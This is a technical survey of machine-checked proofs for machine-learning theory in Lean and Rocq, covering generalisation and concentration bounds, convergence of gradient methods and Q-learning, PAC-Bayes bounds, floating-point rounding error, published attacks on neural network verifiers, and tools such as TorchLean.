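The output of a ReLU network varies continuously with its weights, so the theorem applies to deep networks with a bounded, continuous measure of error. The misclassification rate is not continuous, because a tiny change in the weights can flip an answer. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) covers such cases with a weaker condition, formalised in Lean. The condition requires only that the event in the proof differ from a measurable set by a set of probability zero. It holds for classifiers that depend measurably on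 a finite list of real parameters, as networks do, although Gupta's result assumes that some classifier in the class makes no errors.

The condition cannot simply be dropped. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees learning, but *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) constructs a class of dimension one and a rule that always fits its training data yet fails to learn.

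Sonoda and colleagues prove that the complexity of linear functions on n examples is at most 1/√n, whatever the number of weights, if the inputs and the weight vectors have length at most 1. The main theorem then implies that, with 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the sample averages of all these functions are within 0.05 of the true averages.

These are averages of outputs, but a user who wants to bound an error measure also needs a contraction inequality, which Sonoda and colleagues list as future work. Textbooks use the same inequality to extend a bound from one ReLU layer to the next. The resulting bounds multiply the norms of the layers, so ten layers of norm 3 contribute a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. With 10,000 training examples, dividing by the square root of the sample size still leaves about 590. Adding the inequality to the library would let users state and prove a bound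 for deep networks, but the bound would often be too large to be useful.

### Covering numbers and Dudley's bound

The covering number N(u) of a set is the smallest number of balls of radius u that cover it. An interval of length 1, for example, has N(0.1) = 5. For functions, Sonoda and colleagues define the distance between f and g as the root mean square of their differences on the sample. If every function in the class has size at most c in this sense, Dudley's bound is

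complexity ≤ 4ε + (12/√n)·∫ √(ln N(u)) du,

where the integral runs from ε to c/2. In this version the complexity has no absolute value signs.

The proof uses chaining, which approximates each function by the nearest member of a coarse cover, then by members of finer and finer covers, halving the radius each time. This breaks the function into a sum of small steps. Each level has finitely many possible steps, and the expected maximum of N random quantities of typical size s is at most about s·√(2·ln N), which limits what that level contributes. The integral bounds the sum of these contributions over all levels.

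For the linear functions above with d weights, the covering number is at most (1 + 2/u)^d. As ε shrinks to 0, the integral is about 0.78·√d, so Dudley's bound on the complexity is about 9.4·√(d/n). With 100 weights and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.94, compared with 0.01 from the direct argument. With a million weights and the same number of examples, Dudley's bound is 94. It is therefore most useful for classes that have no convenient formula, and even then the result depends on a good estimate of the covering numbers.

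Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, proved a more general version in Lean. It applies to random processes whose increment between any two points has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation proportional to the distance between the points. They also proved the estimate (1 + 2/u)^d.

### From Efron–Stein to Gaussian concentration

The other main result by Zhang and colleagues is Gaussian Lipschitz concentration. Let X be a list of n independent standard normal variables and f a function with Lipschitz constant L. Then the probability that f(X) differs from its average by t or more is at most

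2·exp(−t²/(2L²)).

This theorem applies directly to a trained network, and its bound does not depend on the number of inputs. If the matrix norms bound the network's Lipschitz constant by 2, and a sensor adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every input, then the output stays within about 0.65 of its average with 99% probability.

The chain of proofs starts with the Efron–Stein inequality. Let Z be a function of independent inputs X₁, …, Xₙ, and let E⁽ⁱ⁾Z be its average over Xᵢ with the other inputs fixed. Then

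Var(Z) ≤ E[(Z − E⁽¹⁾Z)²] + … + E[(Z − E⁽ⁿ⁾Z)²].

For example, if Z is the average of n numbers between 0 and 1, each of the n terms in the variance bound is at most 1/(4n²), so the variance is at most 1/(4n). The Lean proof needed a lemma that replacing one input with a fresh independent copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Zhang and colleagues then used this lemma more than 20 times.

The next step treats a normal variable as the limit of a sum of random signs divided by the square root of their number. In this limit, the Efron–Stein inequality becomes the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, Var(f(X)) ≤ E[f′(X)²]. A bound on the variance gives only weak bounds on large deviations, so the proof moves on to the entropy

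Ent(Y) = E[Y·ln Y] − E[Y]·ln E[Y].

Zhang and colleagues derived the one-dimensional logarithmic Sobolev inequality, Ent(f(X)²) ≤ 2·E‖∇f(X)‖², from a corresponding inequality for random signs by taking the same limit. They extended it to any number of dimensions with a theorem that bounds the entropy by a sum of contributions from the individual inputs.

The last step, known as the Herbst argument, applies this inequality to e^(λf/2), whose gradient is at most λL/2 times the function itself. This gives

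Ent(e^(λf)) ≤ (λ²L²/2)·E[e^(λf)].

Let H(λ) = ln E[e^(λ(f − E[f]))]/λ. Its derivative is Ent(e^(λf))/(λ²·E[e^(λf)]), which is at most L²/2, and H approaches 0 as λ does. Therefore

ln E[e^(λ(f − E[f]))] ≤ λ²L²/2.

By Markov's inequality, f exceeds its average by at least t with probability at most exp(λ²L²/2 − λt). Setting λ = t/L² turns this bound into exp(−t²/(2L²)). The factor of 2 comes from applying the same argument to −f.

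A ReLU network has kinks where the gradient doesn't exist, so Zhang and colleagues average f over small neighbourhoods. This gives a smooth function that is uniformly close to f and has the same Lipschitz constant. They then let the neighbourhoods shrink. Textbooks often omit such approximation arguments.

### The cost, and what the textbooks omit

The whole project has about 30,000 lines of Lean and more than 1,000 theorems and lemmas. It took about 500 hours of supervised work. People planned the proofs, and Claude Code, an AI programming agent running Opus 4.5, wrote most of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the agent proved about 15% of the results alone, 30% from a sketch and 40% from a complete proof in ordinary language. The remaining 15% needed human intervention. Three of the statements they had set out to prove were false, and the agent kept restructuring its attempts until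 a person found counterexamples. Sonoda and colleagues wrote most of their proofs by hand over more than two years.

Both projects had to state assumptions that textbooks omit. For instance, Zhang and colleagues' general bound for least-squares regression assumes that certain suprema are finite and have finite expectations, and that a certain set of functions is nonempty. Such assumptions are needed partly because Lean assigns default values where textbooks leave an expression undefined. It gives the value 0 to the integral of a function that has no finite integral, and to the supremum of an unbounded set of real numbers. A bound on such a default value would be meaningless. The assumptions hold in ordinary applications, but a user still has to prove them each time.

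One theorem in the project is much weaker in Lean than on paper. For linear regression with noise level σ, n examples and a data matrix of rank r, the paper version gives constants C₁ and C₂ such that the squared prediction error is at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − e^(−C₂r). The printed Lean statement fixes the data, the noise level and n before asserting that suitable constants exist, so the constants may depend on all three.

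Almost any method satisfies this version, however bad its predictions, because for given data one can choose C₁ large enough that the error stays below the bound with probability at least ½, and C₂ small enough that 1 − e^(−C₂r) is less than ½. The proof may well produce constants that work for all data, but a user who cites the theorem cannot access them. Stating their values in the theorem would fix this. The underlying general bound has explicit constants.

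### Two versions of Dudley's bound

Zhang and colleagues say they built their development from scratch and that none of the results in their dependency graph existed in Lean 4 before. In the 2026 version of their paper, however, Sonoda and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues' project began with a small amount of existing Lean code, some from their own package and some from Degenne's work on the central limit theorem. Sonoda and colleagues still consider the project independent because of its size and different goals.

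Zhang and colleagues also claim the first formal proof of Dudley's theorem for general processes of the kind described above, and Sonoda and colleagues claim the first systematic treatment of Rademacher complexity. The two claims are compatible. The formal proof of the Efron–Stein inequality was new only to Lean, because Isabelle's Archive has had one since 2023.

The random-sign averages in Rademacher complexity are a process of the general kind, so one team's theorem could have yielded a version of the other's. Instead, there are now two Lean packages that define the covering number differently. Sonoda and colleagues require the centres of the balls to lie in the set, while Zhang and colleagues allow them anywhere in the surrounding space. For the set {0, 1} on the real line and radius ½, the first definition gives 2 and the second gives 1, because a single ball centred at ½ covers both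 points. To combine the packages, a user first has to prove inequalities between the two covering numbers.

### Gradient methods

*Formalization of Complexity Analysis of the First-order Algorithms for Convex Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves convergence rates in Lean for gradient descent and several related methods, including Nesterov's accelerated method. The standard result for gradient descent assumes that f is convex, its gradient is Lipschitz with constant β, and the step size is 1/β. After k steps from x₀, the value of f exceeds its minimum by at most β·‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2k), where x* minimises f.

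The error of a neural network is generally not a convex function of its weights. For example, the network N(x) = abx has two weights in sequence and should reproduce its input. At x = 1 its squared error is (ab − 1)². This error is 0 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), so convexity would require it to be 0 at the midpoint (0, 0), but it is 1 there. The gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves.

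Other Lean results do not need convexity. *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean* (2026) proves Zoutendijk's theorem, which implies that steepest descent with suitable step lengths drives the gradient to zero for a smooth function that is bounded below. However, the gradient is also zero at the bad point (0, 0), and the error of a ReLU network isn't smooth. The paper also describes earlier Lean proofs based on the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, a condition on how sharply a function rises near its critical points. The squared error of a ReLU network has this property because it is piecewise polynomial in the weights. But the usual convergence theorems also require each step to lower the error by enough, which stochastic gradient descent does not guarantee.

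In *ProofLoom*, Wang, Li and Yuan (2026) found that Mathlib had the general foundations in probability and convex analysis for stochastic methods, but few of the definitions and lemmas that connect these foundations to algorithms. Their AI system formalised 33 published algorithms and produced 490,693 lines of Lean. One missing link concerns the random estimate G(x, ξ) of the gradient g(x), where ξ is the randomly chosen example. Papers assume that G(x, ξ) has average g(x) for each fixed x, but use this at the current point xₜ, which is itself random. This step can fail if xₜ depends on the example ξₜ. For example, let G(x, ξ) = xξ, where ξ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The average is 0 for every fixed x, but if x = ξ, then G is always 1. A formal proof therefore has to record that training picks xₜ before it draws ξₜ. Wang, Li and Yuan also report 28 errors, gaps and mismatches in the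 published sources, including a counterexample to a textbook corollary.

Classical theorems that assume shrinking step sizes also don't match common practice, where the step size often stays constant for long periods. Consider θ ← θ − η(θ − ξ), where ξ is random noise with average 0 and variance s². With a constant η, θ keeps moving around its target of 0, and its variance approaches ηs²/(2 − η), or about 0.05·s² for η = 0.1.

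### Q-learning

Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each state. It keeps a table of values q(s, a). After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it updates one entry,

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·max q(s′, b) − q(s, a)),

where the maximum is over the next actions b, γ < 1 discounts later rewards and α is the step size. Shangtong Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved in Lean that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1. He also covered linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of each state as a weighted sum of fixed features.

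The usual proof compares the path of the estimates with the solution of a differential equation. Zhang judged that Mathlib had too little on differential equations and control for this, and used the Robbins–Siegmund theorem instead. In the version he formalised, zₙ is a random, non-negative measure of the error after n steps, and its expected next value, given the past, is at most

(1 − Tₙ)·zₙ + C·Tₙ².

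If the sum of the Tₙ is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, zₙ converges to 0 with probability 1. This method avoided the gap in the library, but the resulting theorem covers only step sizes 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν between ⅔ and 1. Zhang would need either new mathematics or the approach through differential equations to cover ν between ½ and ⅔.

Vajjha's earlier Rocq theorem would have been enough for an older form of Q-learning, in which the step size depends on how often the method has visited each entry. The modern form also requires a proof that the step sizes used at each entry sum to infinity, which Zhang calls highly nontrivial to formalise.

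Zhang's project took three months of part-time work, with help from language models, and he began with no knowledge of Lean. About 1,000 lines, a tenth of the total, prove a single formula. If a process moves between finitely many states with transition matrix P and is now in state y, the expected value of g after k steps is the sum of P^k(y, z)·g(z) over all states z. This is obvious on paper, but Mathlib defines conditional expectation abstractly, so Zhang had to prove that the definition gives this formula. Sonoda and colleagues avoided conditional expectations in their proof of McDiarmid's inequality.

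The Q-learning theorem does not cover deep reinforcement learning. It assumes finitely many states and actions, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and a fixed policy under which every pair can be reached from every other. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a network and usually changes its policy as it learns. The pen-and-paper theory for this case is also incomplete. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves convergence rates for linear Q-learning and leaves nonlinear approximation, which includes networks, to future work.

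### Bounds for a trained network

For a network that training has already fixed, Hoeffding's inequality gives a strong result. With 10,000 held-out examples and 99% confidence, the true error rate is within 0.0163 of the observed one. If the network gets 300 of them wrong, for example, its true error rate is at most 4.63%. Sonoda and colleagues report that Degenne added the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to Mathlib in 2025. It covers martingales, and Hoeffding's inequality is the special case of independent examples. To finish the proof in Lean, a user has to show that

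2·exp(−2·10,000·0.0163²) < 0.01,

or equivalently that e^5.3138 > 200. This follows from e⁵ > 148 and e^0.3138 > 1.36. The theorem still assumes that the held-out examples are independent draws from the same distribution as future inputs, which no proof assistant can check.

To cover the training data, the simplest method adds up the probabilities of failure for all M networks that training could have selected. The gap then becomes

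√(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)).

A million 32-bit weights have 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so with 10,000 examples the bound on the gap is about 33, which is useless because an error rate never exceeds 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples. According to Sonoda and colleagues, Bagnall and Stewart proved a bound of this type in Rocq in 2019 and applied it to small networks. The theorem is too weak for large networks because it gives every setting of the weights equal importance.

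PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by weighting the networks. Before seeing the data, one chooses a probability distribution π over networks, and training then produces another distribution, ρ. Catoni's bound, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states for a general bounded loss, limits how far the average true error under ρ exceeds the average training error. For errors between 0 and 1, the excess is at most

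λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ

with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ at once. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π) measures how far ρ has moved from π, and one must fix λ > 0 in advance. With the best λ, the bound is √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Wang, Li and Yuan formalised a PAC-Bayes argument in Lean for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also perform well. Here ρ is a normal distribution around the trained weights w with variance σ². If π is a normal distribution around 0 with the same variance, their formula for the divergence reduces to ‖w‖²/(2σ²), which depends on the number of weights only through the norm ‖w‖.

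A related approach compresses the network. If π assigns probability 2^(−k) to each network with a k-bit description, a distribution concentrated on one such network has divergence k·ln 2 from π. The table compares the bounds for 10,000 examples at 99% confidence.

| What the bound covers | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| One fixed network, held-out examples | 0.016 |
| All settings of 100 eight-bit weights | 0.17 |
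| All settings of a million 32-bit weights | 33 |
| PAC-Bayes, a million weights, noise as large as a typical weight | 5 |
| PAC-Bayes, a million weights, noise 50 times as large | 0.10 |
| One network with a 280-bit description | 0.10 |

Few networks would still work with noise 50 times as large as their weights. Centring π on the initial weights helps, because then only the change during training counts. More data helps too. With a million training examples, the description can have about 28,800 bits for the same bound of 0.10. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) cites work by Lotfi and colleagues that used PAC-Bayes to obtain informative bounds for deep networks. No one appears to have published a machine-checked proof of such a bound for a particular deep network. The general inequality would not be the main difficulty, because its proof needs little more than Hoeffding's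 lemma, which Sonoda and colleagues proved in Lean, and a standard inequality that compares averages under ρ and π.

Lean also has a theorem for methods that can rebuild their predictor from a small part of the training data. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) proves it in a development of about 4,500 lines, with explicit constants. If the best available predictor has error rate e, the learned one has error rate at most

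e + 12·√(eΓ) + 20Γ,

where Γ is an explicit complexity term. Even when e = 0, the bound is informative only if Γ is below 1/20. To use it for a neural network, someone would first have to show that a small subset of the training examples is enough to reproduce the trained network.

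## Rounding error and the program that actually runs

Because programs round their results, a theorem about an exact network can be false for the program that runs it.

Over the real numbers, the output of the earlier network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) never exceeds 1. Between 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 and 2²⁵, however, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent only even whole numbers. At x = 16,777,218, the exact value of x − 1 is halfway between two representable numbers. The standard rounding rule rounds it to 16,777,216, so the program returns 2. At x = 16,777,220, the same rule rounds x − 1 up to x, so the program returns 0.

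Softmax can fail at much smaller values. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is less than e⁸⁹. If one of a network's outputs is 100, a program that follows the textbook formula divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number". Programmers avoid this by first subtracting the largest output from every output. Over the real numbers this step doesn't change the result, so a theorem about exact softmax applies equally to the program that works and the one that fails.

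### The standard error bound

The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that rounding a single result can cause. It is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁻¹¹ in the common 16-bit format. Unless a result is too large or too small for the format, the computed value of a sum or product is the exact value times (1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ u.

Most of the work in a network consists of dot products x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ. Each term goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, so it picks up at most n factors of the form (1 + δ). If nu < 1, the product of these factors differs from 1 by at most

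γ = nu/(1 − nu),

and the error in the dot product is therefore at most

γ·(|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|).

For n = 4,096 in 32-bit arithmetic, nu is 2⁻¹² and γ is 1/4,095, or about 0.000244. In 16-bit arithmetic nu is 2, so the bound does not apply, and the computation can go badly wrong. If all 4,096 products equal 1 and the program adds them one at a time, the sum stops growing at 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049 and rounds it back down. Adding the products in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, gives exactly 4,096. Each term then goes through only 12 additions, and the same argument gives γ ≈ 0.0064.

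Many graphics processors multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which brings γ back to about 0.000244. If the program then rounds the final sum to 16 bits, that adds a small error. The order of the additions can depend on the processor and the software library, and can change between runs. The bound holds for every order, because no term can go through more than n − 1 additions.

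A theorem about the exact network also holds for the program if the theorem leaves a large enough margin for rounding error. If every computed output of a classifier is within E of the exact one, rounding cannot change the answer when the highest exact output exceeds the others by more than 2E. For the car in the crosswind, the safety proof requires the controller's output to be within 1.25 of a target value. A user can use the network verifier to prove a bound of 1.249 instead, which leaves 0.001 for rounding error.

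For deep networks the worst-case bound may be too large to be useful. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs between −1 and 1, and every weight is 1/64 or −1/64. The absolute values of the products sum to at most 64, so the rounding error is at most about 0.016. A second layer of the same kind can multiply that error by 64, which gives a bound of about 1. Actual errors are usually far smaller because individual rounding errors partly cancel, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

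### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to attack neural network verifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. Their main target was MIPVerify, which passes the whole verification problem to a commercial optimisation program. They trained robust classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs, and considered five ways that the software framework PyTorch can compute a convolution. For each, they found slightly altered images that changed the network's answer even though MIPVerify had ruled out any such image.

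To build the attack, Jia and Rinard first dimmed an image until the verifier only just accepted it as robust, so that dimming it by another ten-millionth would change the verdict. They then made the verifier produce a nearby image that almost changes the classification. Finally, they ran the real program on this image with random changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel until the classification changed. This last step works because rounding makes the outputs fluctuate. When they changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, the outputs moved erratically, although no ReLU unit had switched on or off.

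They also proved that suitable starting images always exist. For each image, take the smallest lead of the correct class over the whole region of permitted changes. This number varies continuously with the image. If it is positive for one image and negative for another, it takes every small positive value somewhere in between, including values smaller than the rounding error. The argument applies to any verifier that doesn't allow for rounding error, but it produces images that the verifier only barely accepts, so it doesn't suggest that an ordinary photograph with a large lead is at risk.

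An attacker who can also choose the weights has more options. Jia and Rinard used this freedom to make another verifier, CROWN, give wrong results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) builds networks that behave differently depending on where they run. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but in 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The result can also depend on the order of additions, since in 64-bit arithmetic 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. An attacker can use such a result as a hidden switch, for instance to swap the network's two classes on one type of device and leave its behavior normal everywhere else.

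All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were vulnerable, including ones that control their own rounding errors. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the network satisfies the safety property when it is computed exactly. Szász and colleagues therefore set a stronger condition for the program. They define its output as the set of all results that can occur on the device, and require the property to hold for every one.

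Interval arithmetic can enclose the exact result of a calculation but miss the result a device computes. A verifier that evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right in double precision, rounding lower ends down and upper ends up, gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact sum. A device that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ instead gets 0, which is outside the interval. If the device always uses one known order, the verifier can follow that order at the same precision, and its interval then contains both the exact and the computed value.

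Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about deployed networks require much more computation. That is plausible for finding the exact range of results over all possible orders of addition, but the standard error bound covers every order and takes little computation. Here it allows an error of about 4, which is 2 × 2⁻⁵³ for the two additions, multiplied by the sum of the absolute values, about 2⁵⁴. A verifier that included this error would not certify the network with the hidden switch, but it would also fail to certify some harmless networks, particularly deep ones.

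### Floating-point arithmetic in the proof libraries

The mathematics behind these bounds is elementary, and Rocq has had a library for it since 2011, when Boldo and Melquiond published Flocq. Flocq separates the format, which determines the available numbers, from the rounding rule, which maps an exact result to one of them. A user can therefore prove a theorem once and apply it to several formats.

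Other Rocq projects build on this. VCFloat takes a floating-point expression and automatically proves a bound on its error. LAProof, published in 2023 by Kellison, Appel and colleagues, proves error bounds for dot products and matrix products, including when numbers become too small for the format. They also proved that a C function correctly multiplies a sparse matrix by a vector. CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, uses Flocq to define what floating-point operations mean. For a small controller written in C, someone could in principle connect a theorem about the network in exact arithmetic to the compiled code. The Rocq development on matrix norms described earlier already covers rounding in a robustness certifier.

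Intel's floating-point work in HOL Light covered basic operations such as division. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs has a formal model of IEEE 754, the floating-point standard that specifies formats, rounding and special values. Users of either system can state claims about rounded arithmetic, but they may have to prove the error bounds for a whole network themselves.

Lean started later. Its built-in floating-point types run quickly, but external code performs their operations, so the kernel has no definitions of them to use in proofs. FloatLib's verified arithmetic filled part of this gap. By 19 November 2026, according to the README of *TorchLean*, FloatLib also had a tactic that takes the Lean code of an operation and proves a bound on its rounding error in any IEEE format. The tactic handles tensors of any shape. The project also had an error bound for a transformer block, if the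 user supplies bounds on the weights and on the exact intermediate values.

### One graph with several kinds of number

People usually train a network in one program, export it to another format and give the exported copy to a verifier. An error in any of these steps can produce a valid proof about the wrong network. *TorchLean* reduces this risk by representing a network in Lean as a graph whose nodes are operations such as matrix products and ReLU. A user can evaluate the same graph with exact real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals. Each tensor's type includes its dimensions, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible dimensions.

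The original version of *TorchLean* has two models of 32-bit arithmetic. One performs each operation exactly and then rounds, which makes error bounds easier to prove. For each operation, a lemma bounds the error of the result in terms of the errors of its inputs, and induction over the graph gives a bound for the whole network. The other model follows the IEEE standard bit by bit, including infinities and "not a number", and can run as a program. *TorchLean* proves that the two models agree on the basic operations when every result is finite.

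The bit-level model is extremely slow. In an experiment on a controller of width 100, one stage of refining the network took about 1,212 seconds in this model and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, a factor of about 80,000. The model can determine what a small computation should return, but it is too slow to train a large network.

### The theorem on backpropagation

Training and some safety proofs need derivatives. For example, proving that a Lyapunov function V decreases requires its slope, and if V is a network, a program usually computes that slope by backpropagation. This method works backwards through the graph, from the outputs to the inputs. Let G be the function that the graph computes, DG(x) its matrix of partial derivatives at x, and s a list of weights for the outputs. The theorem in *TorchLean* states that

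backprop(G, x, s) = DG(x)ᵀs.

For a network with a single output and s = 1, the right side is the gradient.

The theorem assumes exact real arithmetic and a correct derivative rule for each operation in the graph. The proof adds one node at a time and uses the chain rule. When several later nodes use the same value, backpropagation sums their contributions, and the proof shows that this sum is correct. The theorem covers every graph built from such operations, so adding a new operation requires only a proof of its own derivative rule.

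ReLU needs an extra hypothesis because it has no derivative at 0. The theorem applies only if the input to every ReLU unit is non-zero. At 0 the program uses a fixed convention, and the result can be wrong even where the whole network has a derivative. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals x everywhere and has slope 1. If the convention gives ReLU a slope of 0 at 0, backpropagation returns 0 for the slope of f there.

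In training, a ReLU input of exactly 0 is usually rare and does little harm. A safety proof about every state in a region has to handle such points separately, because the boundaries between a ReLU network's linear pieces run through the region. By November 2026, *TorchLean* had derivative proofs for every operation in its table except custom ones, each under hypotheses such as a non-zero divisor. At the kinks, it proves only which convention the program follows for the derivative. None of these proofs bounds the rounding error in a gradient.

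### What *TorchLean* verified

*TorchLean* bounds a network's outputs by computing intervals or linear relaxations for each node, or by checking a certificate from an outside program. The checker recomputes the bounds at each node from those at earlier nodes and rejects any certificate whose bounds it cannot confirm.

*TorchLean* reports results for networks that are small by current standards. One classifies 64-pixel images of digits and has no hidden layer, so only 640 weights and 10 offsets. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 of them against changes of up to 0.02 in every pixel value. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds.

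Another test used 30 handwritten-digit problems in the format of an annual competition for network verifiers. Intervals alone solved none, and *TorchLean*'s linear relaxations solved 6. An outside program found strong enough bounds for 13, but those bounds become results in *TorchLean* only after the Lean checker confirms them. The paper does not give the sizes of the networks.

These 30 checks used Lean's fast 64-bit arithmetic, which the kernel cannot reason about. A successful check therefore means that a program written in Lean accepted the bounds, and the user still has to trust the arithmetic. The same distinction appears in the November README. To turn a successful check into a theorem, a user also needs a proof that the checker is correct and evidence, accepted by the kernel, that the check succeeded.

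### GPU code and compilers

Training and running large networks requires graphics processors (GPUs). *TorchLean* can call GPU code, but Lean does not verify it. Each call is meant to return a result that agrees with the Lean definition of the operation, under stated conditions on shapes, memory layout, rounding and the order of additions. The developers test this agreement and record it as an assumption where they have no proof.

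A theorem about an operation can also cover less of what the GPU computes than its name suggests. FlashAttention computes a transformer's attention layers in small tiles to reduce memory traffic. The code printed in the *TorchLean* paper defines it as ordinary attention and ignores the tile sizes, so the theorem that the two are equal holds by definition. The theorem allows one operation to replace the other in a proof, but it doesn't show that the tiled computation is accurate. By November, the project had also bounded the rounding error of the running softmax calculation that FlashAttention uses, for every IEEE format, but the GPU code itself remained unverified.

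In *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, Koonce (2026) chooses a different boundary between what is proved and what is trusted. A user describes a network in Lean, and the project produces a single graph for an entire training step. An ordinary compiler then turns that graph into GPU code. Koonce proves that the backward pass is correct over the real numbers for five complete architectures, including the image classifier ResNet-34 and a small vision transformer. Further proofs connect each weight update in the generated graph to the training step that the theorems describe.

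These networks are far larger than the ones whose outputs *TorchLean* bounded. Size is less of an obstacle here because the theorems hold for all weights, so proving them requires no calculation with specific weights. They establish that training uses the right formula for the gradient, but not that the trained network is robust or accurate. Koonce measures accuracy by testing. ResNet-34, for example, reached 74.14% on the large image collection ImageNet, within 0.2 percentage points of a reference version in the Python library JAX.

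| Step | *TorchLean* | Koonce |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients over the reals | Theorems for operations and the graphs built from them | Theorems for five complete architectures |
| Rounding | Error bounds for many operations | Trusted |
| From the network's description to a graph | Theorem for a restricted class of programs | Theorems about the graph, but its printed text is trusted |
| Compiler and GPU code | Trusted, with tests | Trusted, with tests |

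Koonce tests the trusted compilers by comparing results. XLA does the training, and IREE compiles the Lean version for comparison with the JAX reference. A compiler bug is likely to show up as a disagreement, unless the same error affects both sides. These tests don't cover untried inputs, and they would probably miss a hidden switch like those of Szász and colleagues if only a device not used in the tests triggered it.

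*TorchLean* can capture the graph of a PyTorch or JAX model and check its structure and types, but according to its README, these checks do not prove that the graph matches the Python program. Proving this would require a formal account of what the Python program means, which theorems of analysis cannot provide.

### Missing theorems and missing models

Proof libraries now contain the main theorems about rounding in ordinary arithmetic. Rocq has had the dot-product bounds since 2023, and Lean gained automatic error bounds for individual operations in 2026. Users of Isabelle or HOL Light may have to prove more themselves, but the proofs are short.

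Exponentials are harder to handle than basic arithmetic. The IEEE standard fixes the results of addition, multiplication, division and square roots, but largely leaves functions such as e^x to software libraries, whose results can differ. Always rounding e^x correctly is difficult because the exact value may lie so close to the midpoint between two adjacent floating-point numbers that a program needs many extra digits to decide which way to round. A proof about softmax or sigmoid therefore needs either an error bound for the particular library or a verified implementation of the function. *TorchLean* provides its own implementations of the most common of these functions.

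The textbook bound on rounding error can grow by a large factor with each layer, as the two-layer example showed, so it may be too loose to be useful for deep networks. Formalising more textbook theorems would not change this. Someone would have to find tighter bounds for the specific network, for instance by using its actual weights and the range of values at each layer.

The largest gap is in models of compilers and GPUs. Compilers may reorder additions or combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation with a single rounding. Some processors replace very small numbers with zero. A proof about the running program has to account for this behavior, and information about it must come from the manufacturer or from tests. *TorchLean* lets a user assume, as a hypothesis of the theorem, that the device's results match the Lean model for finite numbers.

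A weaker assumption is often enough, namely that the device rounds each operation with at least 32-bit accuracy and adds every term once. The standard bound then limits the error of a dot product whatever the order of the additions, so the user doesn't need a model of how the GPU schedules its work. The bound does not cover methods that avoid ordinary dot products, such as Winograd convolution, one of the five methods that Jia and Rinard attacked. Winograd convolution runs faster but has larger rounding errors, and needs its own analysis.

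Another option is to change the network's arithmetic. Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks, which replace floating-point numbers with integers, and Szász and colleagues also consider such arithmetic promising. If inputs and weights are integers between −128 and 127, each product is at most 2¹⁴ in absolute value, and the sum of 4,096 products is at most 2²⁶. This fits in a 32-bit integer, so the processor computes the sum exactly, whatever the order of addition. Rounding occurs only when the program rescales the result for the next layer, and a proof can include that step as part of the network's definition.

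## How fast missing theory gets formalised, with and without AI

In early 2026, Lean users still had no Sobolev spaces in Mathlib and no contraction inequality for extending learning bounds to deep networks. Such a gap only adds work to a proof if someone can fill it in a few weeks, but it prevents the proof if filling it takes decades. Large formalisations used to take teams of people years, but AI systems have become so much faster that tests from 2025 are already a poor guide to their current speed.

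### Filling in single steps

*FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI provers fill in the small steps of a proof that a person has outlined. The steps came from two Lean packages on the theory of machine learning. Sonoda and colleagues' package covers Rademacher complexity, and Optlib adds convex optimisation to Mathlib, including Lagrangian duality and convergence proofs for gradient descent (*OptProver*, 2026). Most proofs in these packages are lists of tactics, so Yang and colleagues wrote a tool that records the state of a proof before and after each line and turns the difference into a separate theorem. The tool produced 4,937 problems, 3,924 of which correspond to a single line.

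One of the source theorems bounds how much a step of gradient descent lowers a function f. Let g be the gradient at x, a the step size, and l the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. After the step, the value of f is at most

f(x) − a·‖g‖² + (l·a²/2)·‖g‖².

If l·a ≤ 1, the last term is at most (a/2)·‖g‖², so the step lowers f by at least (a/2)·‖g‖². A person would write down these two facts and leave their proofs to the prover.

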